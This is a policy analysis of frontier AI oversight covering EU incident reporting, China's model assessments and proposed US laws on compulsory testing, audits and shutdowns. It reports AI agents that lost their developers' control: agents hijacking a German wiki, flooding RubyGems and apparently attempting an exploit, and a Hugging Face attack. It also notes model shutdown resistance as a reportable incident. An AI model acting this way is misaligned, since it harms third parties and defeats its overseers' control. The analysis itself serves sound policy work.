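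OpenAI filed no report about an episode in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Independent security researchers revealed the episode in September, and a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported it. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The episode may not have been reportable if OpenAI is right, but it looks much more like an attempted cyberattack if the researchers' account is correct.

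News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay and the takeover began in the spring. The case also shows a gap in the rules, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, but OpenAI had plainly lost track of them.

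LawAI wants the Commission to clarify whether the reporting duty covers near-misses and attacks by models that are not on the market. It also suggests more lenient treatment for developers that report everything, much as aviation regulators protect pilots who report mistakes. The Code already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Clearer wording would probably help more than leniency, because a company can now leave out an incident on defensible legal grounds.

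Europe's reporting duty has achieved more than its nearest American equivalent, California's law on reporting AI incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold. GovAI also criticises the EU rules because they do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

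### China's security assessment and filing

China regulates AI services more than the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

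The company carries out the assessment, or hires someone to do it, and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national regulator. Officials also question the models directly. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they had tested models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. The procedure is officially only a filing, but it works like a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it.

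A technical document from February 2024 set out what companies had to check. A national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
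| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The test questions had to cover 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image. The rest include discrimination, breaches of trade secrets, and violations of privacy and other personal rights. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

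These pass marks are better suited to controlling ordinary content than weapons instructions. If a model wrongly answers 5% of the questions it should refuse, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A censor might accept that rate for political remarks, especially with other filters in place, but it would give very weak protection against someone who needed only one working set of weapons instructions.

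The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Products that only connect to a model already on file go through a simpler registration with the provincial office. The regulator publishes lists of the accepted services, so the Chinese public can see which products have passed but not how well they did.

China's rules are formally the same for every company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use it without offering it to the public there, so a business can run a powerful model internally without filing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the regulator has no reason to assess their models under these rules.

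The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gets information that a regulator might not get under a voluntary system. Companies must explain where their training data came from and how they labelled it, and give officials technical help during inspections. But because the assessment is mainly about content, the CAC can collect a great deal of information about a model without learning whether it can hack into a bank's computer systems.

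### Hacking, weapons and loss of control in Chinese policy

China's 2024 document told companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests or pass marks for these risks.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It recommends countermeasures, but companies are not required to adopt them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to improving the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not require developers to run particular tests either.

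The most detailed Chinese work on dangerous capabilities has come from researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier risks, which developers can ignore. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings, for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory tested various Chinese and foreign models that year and found that none crossed a red line. Those results are too old to be good evidence about the models of late 2026.

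China does require reporting in a related area, cybersecurity. Since 2021 companies have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about vulnerabilities in their own products within two days of learning of them. A Chinese developer whose model found a vulnerability in the developer's own software would have to report it, whereas participation in the American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is voluntary. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, have warned that the Chinese system also passes vulnerabilities to the intelligence services, which could use them for attacks.

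### Chinese models with open weights

Many of China's strongest models have open weights. A company must file if it offers a service to the public in mainland China, but only uploading a model's weights for others to download does not clearly count as offering a service. The best-known developers also run public chatbots, so they have to deal with the regulator anyway. Under the 2024 document, a company that built a public service on someone else's model had to choose one already on file.

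However, the assessment covers a service with all its filters, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The system does not cover users abroad. The published Chinese requirements did not oblige Moonshot to test Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack before releasing its weights. CAISI and AISI ran such a test in July 2026.

The EU's rules could apply to Chinese developers. If Kimi K3 crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations and Moonshot offered it in Europe, the company would have to give the AI Office the same evaluation, risk assessment and incident reports as OpenAI or Google. In its August requests, the Commission may therefore have asked some Chinese developers for more information about outside safety testing than China's published rules require. Collecting a fine from a company with little business in Europe would be difficult, and by then the model's weights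 could be on thousands of computers.

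## Proposals in Congress for compulsory testing

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a model before release. On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the NSA and generally follow its recommendations before releasing them. Other bills in Congress rely on private auditors, incident reports or emergency shutdowns instead.

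### How the American AI Security Act would work

Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He announced his own bill in September. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

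The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk, so the number of models covered would depend at least partly on how Commerce drafts the rules. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to hand over information about how it trained the model, what safety tests it ran and how it plans to deploy the model. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

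The NSA would have 30 days for the review and could get one 30-day extension. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

The NSA's review can last at most 60 days, but the release can be delayed for longer. If a developer submits a model on 4 January 2027, the NSA has until 3 February to review it, or until 5 March with an extension. If, on 1 February, the NSA recommends a stronger filter against hacking requests, the developer has to build that filter before releasing the model, which could take a week or several months. If the NSA has not completed its review by the end of 5 March, the developer can release the model with the old filter.

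| | Voluntary framework | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | The developer's choice | Compulsory for covered models |
| Dangers tested | Hacking, under the order's benchmark | Hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time for testing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more |
| After a bad result | The developer decides what to do | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
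| If the government is slow | No deadline for deciding whether a model is covered | The developer may release the model |
| Where the rules are | An unpublished document | Commerce Department regulations |

The "recommendations" are conditions that a company must normally meet before it can sell its product. Gottheimer was more direct in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, where he said the government should test new models and then say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". This is a licensing system, although a company gets its licence automatically if the government misses the deadline. Executive Order 14409 would not prevent it, because Congress can give agencies powers that a president has declined to claim.

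Proposals for compulsory testing predate the current dispute. A Senate bill of December 2024, now defunct, would have set up a federal office to review models and banned the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, with steep daily fines for developers that did not comply, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Gottheimer's choice of the NSA suits testing for hacking better than testing for biological risks, because the agency specialises in communications and computer networks. The Energy Department runs national laboratories that study weapons of mass destruction, while the NSA would have to get most of that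 knowledge from others.

### The FRONTIER Act and private auditors

The most thoroughly prepared bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published in June. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order.

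These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The largest would also have to let independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed under the bill, assess their precautions. *The FRONTIER Act*, as filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk partly as a sufficient likelihood that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

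An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that such an order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. It could therefore stop a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which a review before public release would have missed.

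But the bill would not require anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, considers this the bill's main gap. He also worries that auditors paid by the companies they audit could approve models without real scrutiny. An auditor that triggers an emergency order against one client may find it hard to attract others, so the rigour of audits would depend heavily on how readily the government withdrew the licences of lenient auditors.

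The bill is still changing. After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections even though the new bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents. An employee who used that channel would have to rely on whatever protection other laws offered.

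### Shutdowns and incident reports

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

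The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and bring in at least $500 million a year, but accounts differ on which revenue counts. Broadband Breakfast describes it as the operator's earnings from the system in the previous year, while Politico, quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, refers to the company's revenue from AI technologies in general. If only the system's own revenue counts, a new model could be on the market for many months before the law covered it.

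Moran's earlier AI Incident Reporting Act would give the government information but no new power to stop anything. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, such as a model resisting shutdown, the theft of a model's weights, or a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If the bill had been law, Congress could have learned of a dangerous ability while the developer and the administration were still arguing about it, instead of learning about it from the press.

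A more modest approach is to write the existing voluntary system into law. The House Science Committee (2026) has worked on a bill, H.R. 9363, under which developers could sign agreements for classified or unclassified tests. This would give the kind of work CAISI does a firmer legal basis and make it harder for one administration to abolish, but developers could still refuse testing.

### Limits on the power to restrict a model

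In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's two newest models with a letter that did not detail the security concern. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in July that using such legally doubtful powers without due process for the company was a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. The five Senate Democrats who asked for a right of appeal in August also wrote that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework". Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

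A simple law could combine these ideas by requiring officials who restrict a model to record which ability worried them and how they tested it, and to send the findings to Congress. The restriction would lapse after, say, 30 days unless they renewed it, and the developer could appeal to someone outside the agency. In June, written findings would have let Anthropic answer the government's evidence directly, for instance by showing that weaker models could produce the same results.

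A model can do damage while officials are drafting their reasons, so a law could let them act first in an emergency and justify the decision within a few days. Classified evidence is harder to handle, but developers already have some staff with security clearances, and judges can examine secret documents in private.

The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this, because the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The American AI Security Act sets a firm deadline for reviews, but a deadline is little help to a company that considers the NSA's recommendations mistaken unless the company can also challenge them.

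### State laws and the fight to override them

While Congress has debated, three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it requires large developers to publish their plans for managing risks and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties. Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, also requires outside audits, and its first requirements take effect in January 2027.

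None of these states tests models before release. Their laws mostly require developers to explain their precautions to the public. Even the largest California fine is small compared with the $20 million a day in Lieu's bill. Congress may override these state laws, and that possibility has caused more disagreement than the federal safety rules.

Technology companies have wanted a single national standard for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband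 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the cost of three laws that apply to a few very large developers.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, came out against the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about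 risks, but it would still have displaced the main duties in all three state laws.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the federal rules into a minimum, so that states could keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lieu also rejects any bill that would stop states from going further. A federal minimum would leave companies with some of the differences between state laws that they complain about, but it would at least keep those laws in force if the federal system started badly. It would be odd to override working state laws with a federal one whose auditors do not exist yet.

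### What the developers propose

The developers' own ideas mostly involve outside scrutiny without a government veto. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic planned to offer its evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

Evaluators working inside a company could notice problems long before any release, including in models the company never means to sell. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would see a model only when it was nearly ready. But the company lets the evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. Gottheimer also argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

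Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's readers that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Compulsory approval by the NSA would be a much bigger concession for the companies. OpenAI had objected to lasting government control over access when it limited the release of GPT-5.6.

### Equal treatment

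Supporters of compulsory review argue that it would treat companies alike. Sexton notes that the government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 after one phone call about a bypass, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, stayed on the market. He thinks decisions based on a company's relationship with the White House could slow innovation and let more dangerous models through. A law would also bind a developer that wanted to leave the voluntary system and a future administration that had lost interest in it.

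A legal duty that applies equally to every developer can still lead to unequal decisions. The NSA would write separate recommendations for each model, and it is part of the Pentagon, which still treats Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The NSA could ask Anthropic for a filter that takes three months to build and a rival for one that takes a week. If the recommendations stayed secret, outsiders could not tell whether the models differed enough to explain this. Sexton sees the same danger in giving the decision to any part of the executive branch, and wants evaluations to be as public as practicable.

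He compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, all of which he says the United States checks before they reach the public. The comparison works for medicines and nuclear plants, but American car makers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, and regulators usually step in afterwards with investigations and recalls. This system is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Gottheimer's bill, so the history of product safety supports either approach.

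### Delay, staff and market power

Compulsory review could slow down the defenders it is meant to protect. If they could not use a new model during a 60-day review, they would lose about 30% to 50% of the four to seven months they have before open-weight models catch up. Commerce could avoid most of this loss by letting trusted partners use the model while the NSA tests it. Sexton recommends staged releases of this kind, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure.

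Regulators can also be far slower than the companies they supervise. Sexton notes that developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act. In June 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had been using for years. Gottheimer's deadline prevents such delays at the review stage, but only by letting models through when the government misses it.

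The strength of the law would therefore depend on staff. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the NSA has enough specialists for two reviews at once, and that each review takes 45 days. In a year it could finish

2 × 365 / 45 ≈ 16 reviews

If developers submitted 30 new or substantially modified models, they could release 14 of them without a completed review. Officials might respond by rushing reviews, or by defining "substantial modification" so narrowly that few updates counted. CAISI could help if it had more money, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, whichever bill passes.

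Critics also fear that compulsory review would entrench the largest developers. OpenAI and Google have lawyers, secure facilities and staff who already know the officials, and they can survive two months without revenue from a new model more easily than a start-up can. Very few start-ups train models large enough to qualify, which weakens this objection. The voluntary framework also already favours the companies that have seen its text, and published regulations would remove that advantage. The burden would still fall hardest on a newcomer training its first covered model. Congress could help by paying for the tests and letting developers ask early whether their models are covered.

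### Would companies tell the government less?

A developer that expects a bad test result to delay its product has a reason to run fewer tests or record less. Gottheimer's bill would require companies to submit information about their own safety tests, and the most careful company might then have the most damaging material to submit. Companies may also hesitate to report flaws in one another's models. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of business as a result of Amazon's warning about Fable 5.

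Europe offers limited evidence on whether the threat of a ban discourages disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their July break-ins to the European Commission even though it was days from gaining the power to restrict their models. But OpenAI did not report its agents' activity on RubyGems, and the AI Office found both companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Companies seem to keep disclosing under the threat of a ban but become more careful about what they consider reportable.

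Lawmakers can reduce the problem by punishing concealment more severely than bad results. A developer that found a dangerous capability and reported it promptly might have to restrict the model temporarily but would pay no fine, while one that hid the same finding could face heavy penalties. Minimum testing requirements would also help, because a company could not avoid bad results by not testing. Keeping some of CAISI's technical work separate from release decisions would also be sensible.

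### Free speech

A company could also argue that compulsory review violates the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system partly because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision.

Courts have not settled how far this reasoning applies to AI models. They have treated published computer code as speech, so a developer that wants to post a model's weights for anyone to download would probably have the strongest case. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers looks more like a service provider. The government would reply that it is testing what a model can do, such as break into a network, not objecting to any opinion.

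Gottheimer's deadlines would help in such a case because they prevent officials from blocking a model by never deciding. Quick access to a judge would help more, and would address much of the complaint about due process. A review limited to hacking and weapons would be much easier to defend than one that let officials object to a model's political answers.

### The votes

Any of these bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then. In September Obernolte hoped to combine his package into one bill for a vote in December, but his dispute with Trahan over state laws has made that harder. Gottheimer's bill, introduced only in November, went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees and will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

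The next Congress will be more favourable to these proposals. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats will control the committees, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. Lieu will join the House leadership in January.

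Passing a law is much harder. Opponents can block most Senate bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. About 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety were Republicans.

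Trump opposes new restrictions on AI companies, and his term runs until January 2029. But he signed the White House Accord, which says it may make sense to turn its promises into law, so he might accept a bill based on company audits. Sponsors could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Members of both parties are already trying to do this with limits on chip exports to China.

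Democrats disagree on what to pass. Trahan favours audits, Lieu favours shutdown powers and Gottheimer favours NSA reviews. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. On 24 November Gottheimer and Moran introduced another bill, the RSI Safety Act, which is intended to help the government learn about AI systems that improve themselves, according to Targeted News Service.

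Incident reporting and outside audits have the best chance of passing, since they already have Republican sponsors and some support from developers. Compulsory approval before release would probably require either a change of position by the White House or an incident much worse than those of summer 2026. Gottheimer, who said in November that "we're not going to be able to boil the ocean on day one," expects to begin with a few national security measures.
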